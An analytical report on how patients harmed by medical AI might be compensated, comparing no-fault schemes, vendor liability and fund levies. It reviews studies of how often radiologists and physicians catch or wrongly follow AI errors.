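The US vaccine injury compensation program is not especially cheap to run. In the 2025 fiscal year, petitioners received $143 million and lawyers' fees and costs came to $64 million, or 45 cents for every dollar that reached a petitioner. That excludes spending on the government's lawyers, medical reviewers and special masters. In 2006, Studdert, Mello and colleagues put the overhead of ordinary US malpractice litigation at 54 cents per dollar of compensation. The program's costs are high partly because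 the two sides still argue about causation. About 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury.

### Patient injury schemes in the Nordic countries and New Zealand

Nordic schemes cover medical care in general, so they are closer to what a patient harmed by AI would need. In Denmark, she would apply to a public compensation body, Patienterstatningen, whose main test is whether an experienced specialist would have acted differently and so would probably have prevented the injury. Patienterstatningen's *Behandlingsskader Landstal 2025* (2026) confirms that this covers harm from a delayed diagnosis. Sweden's insurer for publicly funded care, Löf (2026), uses a similar test and does not pay merely because treatment did not give the result the patient wanted. "No-fault" is therefore a slightly misleading name for these schemes,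 because they judge the care against a high standard, even though nobody has to prove that a particular doctor was negligent.

| Scheme in 2025 | New claims | Share of decisions in the patient's favour | Paid to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccines | 1,300 | 80% | $143 million |
| Norway | 8,382 | 24% | NOK 1,063 million |
| Denmark | 16,621 | 25% | DKK 899 million |
| Sweden | 22,800 | just over 40% | just under SEK 740 million |

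Norway's scheme, which publishes the most about its speed and costs, took 225 days on average to decide whether a patient was entitled to compensation, and successful patients waited 406 days from claim to payment (NPE's *Årsrapport 2025*). Its running costs were about NOK 297 million (calculated from its wage bill of NOK 148 million, which was 49.8% of the total), or 28 øre for every krone it paid out. This is well below the American figures, though it excludes the cost of the separate body that hears appeals.

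Awards can be small. Sweden's average payment for surgical injuries in 2025 was about SEK 40,000, roughly $4,000. Norway's scheme pays only for losses that the country's generous sick pay and social security do not cover. An American fund would have to pay more for each injury or leave patients with more of the loss.

New Zealand covers medical injuries through a public accident insurance scheme, ACC, and in return generally bars patients from suing for compensation. Patients have to prove that treatment, or the lack of it, caused an injury that was not a necessary or ordinary part of the treatment. In roughly five years to October 2025, ACC accepted 1,103 claims over omitted or late care and rejected 1,268, according to RNZ's *ACC paid out $92m to people who didn't receive medical treatment* (2025). It paid NZ$46 million to 444 people for late or missed diagnoses, about NZ$104,000 each.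 ACC's *Financial Condition Report 2025* (2025) shows that levies fund treatment injury claims by earners but not by anyone else. Earners pay these levies themselves, so a clinic or software vendor pays no more when it harms more patients.

### Separating the injury from the disease

An injury table suits vaccines because most people who are vaccinated are healthy, the date is recorded, and a reaction tends to follow within a known period. The woman in the mammogram example, however, already had cancer, so her injury is the difference between what happened to her and what would have happened if someone had found the tumour 18 months earlier.

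*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Alex Chan, 2026) shows that the effect of making an AI's owner liable depends on how detailed the medical record is. The paper models AI that acts as the doctor, but much the same problem arises under supervision. If the record separates the system's avoidable errors from the natural course of the disease and from the patient's failure to follow advice, the law can charge the owner for the errors. If the record isn't detailed enough to do this, making the owner pay for bad outcomes also insures patients against the results of ignoring advice. No-fault compensation changes who finances the payment, but somebody still has to decide which injuries qualify.

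Mammography is one of the easier cases, since the old images still exist. A fund could mix a claimant's scan with a few dozen others and ask several radiologists to read them, without telling them which patient had cancer. If most of them saw the tumour, it was probably visible at the time. It would be much harder to reconstruct how sick a man looked in an emergency department when a triage system gave him low priority.

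Vendors also control part of the record. Alex Chan warns of "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers shape the logs and warnings that their future liability depends on. A fund should therefore specify in advance what a tool must log, such as its score, its software version and whether the radiologist saw the output before deciding. If a log is missing, the fund could presume in the patient's favour.

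The Nordic tests would also need revising. Denmark has a separate rule for injuries from faulty technical equipment, but it accounted for only 18 successful claims in 2025. A tool that misses a tumour while working as designed may not count as faulty. The woman would then have to rely on the specialist test, which assumes that a human reads the scan. If AI tools become better than experienced specialists at finding a certain type of tumour, a patient whose clinic used a poor tool could lose her claim because no specialist would have seen the tumour either.

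### When the vendor accepts liability

Some vendors accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics sells LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The FDA authorized it in 2018 through the De Novo pathway. Staff at a family doctor's clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No specialist checks the images. In its brochure, Digital Diagnostics says that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms".

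The arrangement makes sense because a family doctor usually can't read retinal photographs well enough to correct the software. Few clinics would buy the product if they had to answer for a diagnosis they could not check. In 2019 the AMA made the same principle its policy, saying that developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry medical liability insurance. It has since extended this demand to AI companies generally. The American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable* similarly expects vendors to bear more risk if regulators clear radiology AI for autonomous use. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, has also written on the subject with experts from Stanford and Harvard (Digital Diagnostics (2023)).

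A patient can be legally better off without a supervising clinician. The maker of LumineticsCore, which checks for retinopathy without one, has already said that it is responsible for the software's performance if it misses her disease, whereas the vendor of a supervised mammogram tool that misses her cancer will probably blame the radiologist.

LumineticsCore is an unusually easy product to insure, though. It answers one question about one disease, and in the trial behind its authorization it detected about 87% of the patients who should have been referred, so an insurer can price the risk of a missed case. Retinopathy also tends to develop slowly, so the next annual test may catch a missed case before the patient loses any sight. A system that drafts reports on every kind of chest X-ray can fail in many more ways, some of them fatal within days. The vendor's promise covers only the algorithm,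 so a clinic that ignores a referral would still be liable for that mistake. A promise made in a contract with the clinic also may not give the patient a claim of her own.

A legislature could require vendors to carry insurance instead of relying on them to buy it voluntarily, as Doctronic did for its prescription pilot in Utah. Denmark already requires private hospitals and specialists to insure against patient injuries for much of their work. Patients still apply to Patienterstatningen, which in 2025 accepted 29.4% of these claims and awarded DKK 31 million. Compulsory insurance alone does not help someone who cannot prove that the vendor is liable.

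### One injury under four rules

Suppose the woman in the mammogram example has losses of $600,000, of which $350,000 is for medical costs and lost earnings and $250,000 is for pain and suffering. No damages cap applies, and in a shared enterprise the vendor has agreed to bear 50% of any loss, the clinic 30% and the radiologist 20%. Under all four rules, she has to show that the delay harmed her.

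| Rule | What else she must prove | Who pays if she succeeds | What she gets if she can prove neither negligence nor a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice only | The radiologist was negligent | The radiologist's insurer, $600,000 | Nothing |
| Vendor product liability only | The tool was defective | The vendor or its insurer, $600,000 | Nothing |
| Shared enterprise | The clinic used the tool and the reading was wrong | Vendor $300,000, clinic $180,000, radiologist $120,000 | $600,000, less legal fees |
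| No-fault fund | Her case meets the fund's criteria for a missed cancer | The fund, $600,000 | $600,000 |

If her lawyer takes a third, as is common, she keeps $400,000 from any of the court claims. A fund that paid lawyers separately, as the vaccine programme does, would leave her with the full amount.

The fund's levy must cover such awards. If vendors paid it on three million scans a year and 30 women qualified for $600,000 each, the awards would cost $18 million, or $6 a scan. Running costs at Norway's rate would bring the levy to $7.68. The vaccine tax can be much lower because compensated injuries are rarer, at about two per million doses in HRSA's figures, and the average award is smaller. If ten times as many women qualified, the levy would be about $77 a scan, for a tool that might sell for $10. That wouldn't mean the fund was wasting money, since the levy would move losses that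 patients now bear into the price of the tool.

Often nobody can say whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved the patient. Suppose experts think it would have given the woman a 40% chance of avoiding her loss. Since 40% is less than "more likely than not", many courts would award nothing, though some states allow a partial claim for a lost chance. A fund could pay 40% of the loss, or $240,000. This might be a better reason to set up a fund than saving on legal fees, since many AI injuries will be late diagnoses.

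### Keeping vendors careful

The usual objection to a fund is that it removes the reason to be careful. This objection is fair for the vaccine tax, because a manufacturer pays the same 75 cents whether its vaccine injures many people or none.

The standard answer is experience rating, which sets each vendor's levy by its claims record, as insurers do for employers in US workers' compensation. Assume that one vendor's tool leads to 20 successful claims per million scans and another's to five, at $600,000 each. Before the scheme's running costs, the first vendor would pay $12 a scan and the second $3. The first could save up to $9 a scan by making its tool as good as the second's, which would be a strong incentive if the tool sells for $10 a scan.

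Basing each vendor's levy on its claims works badly for small vendors. A vendor that handles 100,000 scans a year and causes, on average, one qualifying injury per 100,000 will have no claims in about 37% of years and at least two in about 26%. Its levy would vary by chance even if its quality stayed the same. A fund could average claims over several years, or set the levy partly by regular tests of how many cancers each tool misses. Tests would detect differences in quality sooner, though vendors might tune their tools to the test.

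The fund could also have a right to recover its money from a careless vendor. It would pay the woman her $600,000 first, and then sue the vendor if, for example, the vendor had known for a year that its tool missed tumours like hers and had done nothing. The fund would be a much stronger plaintiff than she would be, because it would have the claims from every clinic and the money to hire experts. It could have the same right against a clinic that gave its radiologists too little time to check the scans.

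Experience abroad gives only weak evidence about how no-fault compensation affects incentives. Löf reports that the average payment for surgical injuries in Sweden, adjusted for inflation, fell by a third between 2017 and 2025, while the number of paid claims stayed roughly level. It takes the lower payments as a sign that injuries are becoming less severe. Sweden has also run large patient safety programmes, so the figures do not show that no-fault compensation made surgery safer. But they are hard to reconcile with the fear that such compensation makes hospitals careless. One of the Norwegian scheme's official tasks is to supply data for preventing injuries, but NPE says its tight budget makes it hard to prioritize further work on patient safety.

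Federal preemption could undermine the fund's right of recovery in the United States. If the fund took over the patient's state-law claim, a vendor whose device had premarket approval could block that claim under *Riegel*. Congress could avoid this by giving a federal fund its own federal claim. A state could not create a federal claim, so it would have to rely on its levy for those devices. The vendor might argue that federal law also preempts a levy that rises with the number of injuries.

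## Whether clinicians catch wrong advice from AI

The case for limiting vendor liability depends on clinicians catching a high share of the AI's dangerous errors, while supporters of full vendor liability expect that share to be low. The earlier examples assumed that radiologists catch 80 of every 100 dangerous errors, but most experiments have found a lower rate.

A low catch rate can have two explanations, with different implications for liability. Some cancers are so faint that most radiologists would miss them with or without AI. Others are visible, but the radiologist passes over them because the software did not mark them. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart only if they know what radiologists find in the same scans without the software.

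### Cancers the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026) made this comparison with ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged 60 mammograms unaided, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial tool from Lunit. The tool outlined suspicious regions and scored each out of 100, but hid regions that scored below 10. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

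The researchers chose the scans so that the tool would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, 26 of which showed cancer.

On the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. A typical reader found ten of the 14 alone but caught only five or six when using the tool. Faint tumours cannot be the main reason, because the same readers had found most of them without help. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, understates the drop by calling it a 32 percent difference. Sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points, which is 45% of the unaided figure.

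On cancers the tool missed, readers also made slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), at 0.44 a second compared with 0.47 unaided. Fixations also shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues' abstract links the shortening to the tool's false alarms, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* links it to the missed cancers. Taib and colleagues interpret the gaze data as showing that readers searched less thoroughly. But over a 25-second reading, the difference in fixation rate comes to less than one fixation. It is hard to see how that alone could cause a reader to miss four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

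Readers did better with the tool even on the 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged, correctly giving the all-clear in 39% of cases, compared with 21% unaided. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious on their own. Only two did so with the tool, even though it had put three marks on the mammogram. Those marks had scores of 35 and 10, and such low scores may have reassured readers. Taib and colleagues suggest that vendors set their thresholds to avoid missed cancers, since readers can dismiss a false alarm. They add that this should not mean more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

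Every reader used the tool in the second round, which leaves some doubt about whether the tool caused the change in their results. Readers who had simply become more reluctant to recall women would also have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. The tool may well have caused that reluctance, but a study that randomized the order could have ruled out other causes. The readers also had little experience with AI, and might have learned to distrust this tool after working with it for a year.

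### Advice that researchers made wrong on purpose

In the best-known earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They showed the radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

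| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but when the advice was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These figures probably overstate the danger to patients. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, and a rating could count as wrong without changing what happened to the woman. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also cautions that the system was simulated and that, because of its error rate of 12 in 40, the results can't be applied directly to practice.

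A 2026 experiment in Milan found a weaker effect. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling them. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own judgment, and in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. The least experienced followed it more often than the most experienced (41.7% against 30.0% when they saw it first), but with only six readers, the differences by experience are uncertain. Overall, the radiologists did not follow about two thirds of the altered recommendations, which is better than in the other two studies but below the 80% in the earlier examples.

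Clinicians other than radiologists also follow wrong advice from AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes similar results in pathology and in chest radiography. In chest radiography, clinicians followed incorrect advice even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI.

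A language model's fluency may make its errors harder to catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers put clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group. About 70% of the participants consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger than the group average, since some physicians never looked at it.

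*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of ways to help physicians notice such errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a red, amber or green signal summarizing three other language models' assessments of its answer. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The result suggests that how often physicians catch errors depends partly on how the vendor designs the product. It also complicates the idea of human supervision, because the physicians did better with signals from other AI systems about which answers to doubt.

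Doctors can also read an image correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested residents in breast imaging with false risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct BI-RADS category, the residents still changed the patient's management to match the AI's error. A study that counted only correct readings would have recorded a success if the woman's radiologist had described the shadow correctly but sent her home because of the software's low risk estimate.

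### When the doctor overrules a correct answer

A clinician who can correct the software's errors can also reject its correct answers. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, observed both at a hospital in Strasbourg. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a radiologist or a commercial AI program read each case first, and four other radiologists then reviewed it with the first reader's marks on the screen. These second readers could accept a mark, delete it or add a new one.

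The first reader missed a cancer 52 times, and the second reader found it in 20 of those cases (38%). That is close to Taib and colleagues' 39%, although it combines the AI's misses with those of human first readers. The second readers also deleted 13 marks that the AI had correctly placed on cancers, mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. They never deleted a correct mark from a human colleague. If about half of the 316 correct marks on cancers came from the AI, as the random allocation implies, the second readers rejected roughly 8% of the AI's correct findings.

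These radiologists seem to have been more sceptical of the AI than of each other. Their odds of correcting a first reader's error were about twice as high when the first reader was AI, mainly because they removed its false alarms. They corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew whether the first reader was AI or human, and 13.6% when they did not. The AI had raised many more false alarms than the human first readers, so distrust was a fairly sensible response, but it also led them to lose 13 correct findings. Automation bias therefore isn't a fixed trait of doctors, and how much they defer to a tool probably depends on what they have seen it get wrong.

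If the software is good enough, a doctor's changes may do more harm than good overall. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians worked on written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to the model, even though on its own it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it.

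In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the journal *JAMA* that this is a general pattern. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that they cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. The analysis found that combining humans and AI improved results where humans alone did better than AI alone, but that adding a human worsened results where AI alone did better. Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

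Two of Emanuel's co-authors have a financial interest in AI that works without doctors. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Some of the comparisons also put the doctors at a disadvantage. In one, a Microsoft AI system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Still, the argument is a problem for both sides of the liability debate, because both tend to assume that a more active supervisor makes patients safer.

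Radiologists still seem to improve cancer detection over AI alone in mammography. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reviews ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that compared combinations of readers on the same women. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, and AI with one radiologist found 104% as many. Adding the radiologist thus increased the number of cancers found by about 6%, though given the margins of error, the real increase could be close to zero or about twice as large.

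### The Swedish trial

Although readers with AI miss many of its errors, AI-supported screening found more cancers than standard screening in the largest randomized trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* in January as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

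ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, are those that screening did not find and a doctor diagnosed within about two years. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but the 12% difference could be due to chance. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group (80.5%) and 262 of 355 in the standard group (73.8%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detection did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

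Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have gone unnoticed until the next screening round, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding them raises the measured sensitivity even if it does not prevent an interval cancer. Earlier treatment may still have helped some of these women.

Even so, this is strong evidence that supervised AI can be at least as safe as two radiologists without it. American clinics normally have one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI-STREAM, a Korean study of single reading, may be a better guide for them. According to the same review of mammography trials, AI-STREAM found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, but it was not randomized.

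Radiologists can also perform better with AI in laboratory studies when researchers do not fill the test with AI errors. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were more accurate overall with AI than without it. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after Taib and colleagues' paper, *Radiology* published another study in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists' detection rate. He argues that researchers should evaluate the radiologist and the software as a pair.

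### How both results can hold

A simple formula shows how a team can do well even if its human member catches few of the software's errors:

Team sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × c

Here s is the share of cancers the AI flags, a is the chance the reader accepts a correct flag, and c is the catch rate. The first part of the formula covers the cancers the AI flags, and the second covers those it misses.

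Suppose that s is 0.90 and a is 0.95. Of 1,000 women with cancer, the AI flags 900, and the reader accepts 855 of those flags and wrongly rejects 45. If the catch rate c is 0.39, as Taib and colleagues measured with the tool, the reader finds 39 of the 100 cancers that the AI misses. The team then finds 894 cancers in all, a sensitivity of 0.894. If the reader stayed as alert as in the unaided round, c would be 0.71 and the team would find 926. Losing almost half of the catch rate lowers sensitivity by only 3.2 percentage points, because the catch rate applies only to the one cancer in ten that the AI misses.

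The formula also shows when a reader reduces the number of cancers found. In this example, AI alone would find 900, six more than the team with the lower catch rate, because that team's reader adds 39 cancers but wrongly rejects 45. To break even, the reader would have to catch at least 45% of the cancers the AI misses. If the AI found 92% of cancers, as the Strasbourg figures suggest, the reader would have to catch 72% of the rest. If it found 95%, a reader who rejected one correct flag in 20 would have to catch 95% of the rest. This is one way Emanuel's pattern could arise. The formula ignores false alarms, however, so it doesn't show that the radiologist should be removed. A clinic that recalled every woman the software flagged might send far too many healthy women for further tests.

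The result depends heavily on s, which varies with how researchers count cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) found that the version used in the Swedish trial gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of cancers detected by Norwegian screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. If the highest score counts as a flag, and the mix of the two matches the Swedish trial's standard group, s is about 0.76. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Google's system found only 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%, but the count covered 39 months of follow-up and so included tumours that may have been invisible at the time of the scan.

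With s at 0.76, the catch rate c matters more. The team's sensitivity is 0.82 if c is 0.39 and 0.89 if c is 0.71. The 0.82 is close to the 80.5% in the Swedish trial, but this is partly coincidence, because the values for a and c come from elsewhere and some of the Swedish scans had two readers.

So the Swedish trial does not show that radiologists catch the software's errors. Most of the benefit could come from cancers that the AI flagged and a radiologist would otherwise have missed. The source of the benefit matters little to someone deciding whether to use the tool, but it matters a lot for liability, as the first example shows. With a catch rate of 0.39, the team misses 106 of the 1,000 cancers. In 45 of these cases, the software is right and the reader overrules it, so the patient would have little reason to blame the vendor. In the other 61, both miss the cancer. About 32 of those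 61 women would have had their cancer found if the reader had been as alert as without the tool. They lost some of the protection that supporters of a limit rely on, apparently because the software was present.

### What it would take to measure the catch rate in practice

None of the experiments gives a catch rate that a court or legislature could apply to ordinary clinics. Two thirds of the mammograms in Taib and colleagues' test showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the Swedish trial. Readers who expect cancer may search harder than usual, which would make the catch rate in clinics lower. The test's tool was also wrong on almost half of the scans, which should have made readers more suspicious of it than they would be of a good commercial product. But nobody's life depended on their answers, and a radiologist in a clinic can often compare a scan with the woman's earlier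 ones. The catch rate in clinics could therefore be higher or lower than 39%.

The technology has also changed. A newer version of the software used in the Swedish trial gives its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but does no better on interval cancers. The language models in the early trials are now several generations old. Better software makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice, so clinicians could catch a smaller share of them even as patients become safer.

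The closest thing to field data comes from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists read each scan, and each could choose whether to use software from Vara, which employed some of the researchers. The software assessed every woman's scans and labelled 57% of them "normal", but showed the label only to radiologists who had chosen to use it. The researchers therefore know which scans the software labelled normal even when no radiologist saw the label.

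The two readers and their colleagues found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans labelled normal (13 per 100,000) when at least one radiologist used the software, and 25 among 107,164 (23 per 100,000) when neither did. The first rate was 0.55 times the second, the same ratio as between 39% and 71% in Taib and colleagues' experiment. This match is limited evidence because it involves only 45 cancers, and because radiologists often decided whether to use the software after seeing its label, so the two groups of scans may have differed. The researchers adjusted their main results for this problem, but not these counts.

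To find those 20 cancers, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans the software had labelled normal, or about 95 for each cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything, and there would have been considerably fewer recalls. On these figures, the human check of "normal" scans protected very few women, though it would have mattered greatly to each of them.

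The German software also had a safety net, which alerted radiologists when they called a scan normal that the software rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected it the other 1,156 times, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. The researchers plan to find out after two to three years of follow-up, which would give a much better estimate of how often radiologists overrule a correct warning.

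To measure the catch rate properly, a clinic would need to record the radiologist's first judgment, the software's output, whether and when the radiologist saw it, and the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping most of these records and counting changes both from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line whenever they disagree with the software. But a log of disagreements would not include the woman in the mammogram example, because her radiologist and the software agreed.

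Cases like hers appear only when someone later diagnoses the cancer. To count them, the clinic would have to link its records to a cancer registry for at least two years, and have radiologists reread the old scans blind, as a compensation fund might, to see which tumours were visible. It could then take all the visible cancers that the software missed and calculate the catch rate, which is the share that the radiologist found. A screening programme could hide the "normal" label at random to test whether the software lowers this rate. The trial would need about 260,000 scans labelled normal in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one in Germany.

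A cheaper method would be to slip old scans with known cancers that the software had missed into radiologists' ordinary work, and to withdraw them before anyone issued a report. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, with images of weapons. A few hundred planted scans could give a usable estimate of how often radiologists at one health system catch one tool's misses, although radiologists who know about the planted scans may read more carefully than usual.

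## What makes supervision work or fail in daily practice

The same radiologist can supervise medical AI well in one clinic and poorly in another. To supervise well, a clinician needs enough time for each case, the information the software used, a chance to judge the case before seeing the software's output, the skill to do the task unaided, and the authority to reject the output. Researchers have studied the effects of workload quite well but have very little evidence about authority.

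### What happened to drug alerts

Hospital doctors have long had to respond to software throughout the day. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the electronic record may interrupt with an alert about an allergy or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

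Most of these overrides were probably right. Fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy, and the most common recorded reaction was itching. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could safely silence 52% to 70% of the alerts, though a patient who has received a drug before may not have tolerated it.

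More worryingly, prescribers overrode alerts at almost the same rate whatever the patient's history. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before, and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of this. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%.

Prescribers also enter a reason in the record, and 42,317 times they chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. A court that found this entry in a patient's record might wrongly conclude that the doctor had considered the risk. A ticked box saying that a radiologist reviewed the AI's output could mislead a court in the same way.

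The Alabama rate is unusually high. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. Inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so a high override rate does not by itself show that doctors are careless. Only five of the 44 studies in the review examined what happened to patients.

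*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* attributes high override rates to alerts with little clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases. The number of alerts probably matters too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. But nurses on busier wards may get more alerts and also be more tired, which could explain the difference.

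Drug alert software checks a doctor's decisions, whereas supervised AI is supposed to have a doctor check the software's output. In both cases, one response is right nearly every time and can become a habit. Doctors learn to dismiss alerts from a poor system, and they may learn to agree with a good mammogram tool.

### Minutes available and minutes needed

AI often makes clinicians faster, particularly when it finds nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds for normal scans but did not change it for scans with findings. Radiologists therefore spent less time on the scans that would include any cancer the AI had missed.

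Faster reading does not always reduce accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading time fell from six seconds to three with no significant change in accuracy. The same review of AI and human interpretation describes radiologists whose reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds when they used AI-drafted chest X-ray reports, and who became better at detecting several abnormalities. (The corresponding author worked for the developer.) However, three radiologists in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* needed between 29 and 37 seconds on average just to check the text of an X-ray report for errors. They were looking for mistakes, and their reports may have been longer, but it seems unlikely that anyone could check a draft as thoroughly and also study the image in 20 seconds.

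Doctors also supervise AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used one for 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts and judged that 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as stating that a patient had diabetes or giving the wrong dose of a drug. If the other drafts had such errors at the same rate, about 400 of the 7,545 needed a correction this important, or roughly 13 per physician over the two-month pilot.

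Physicians made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data. That does not prove neglect, since 68% of the assessed drafts had no problems at all. The differences between physicians are harder to explain, as one changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in these rates as an early sign that physicians are becoming less careful.

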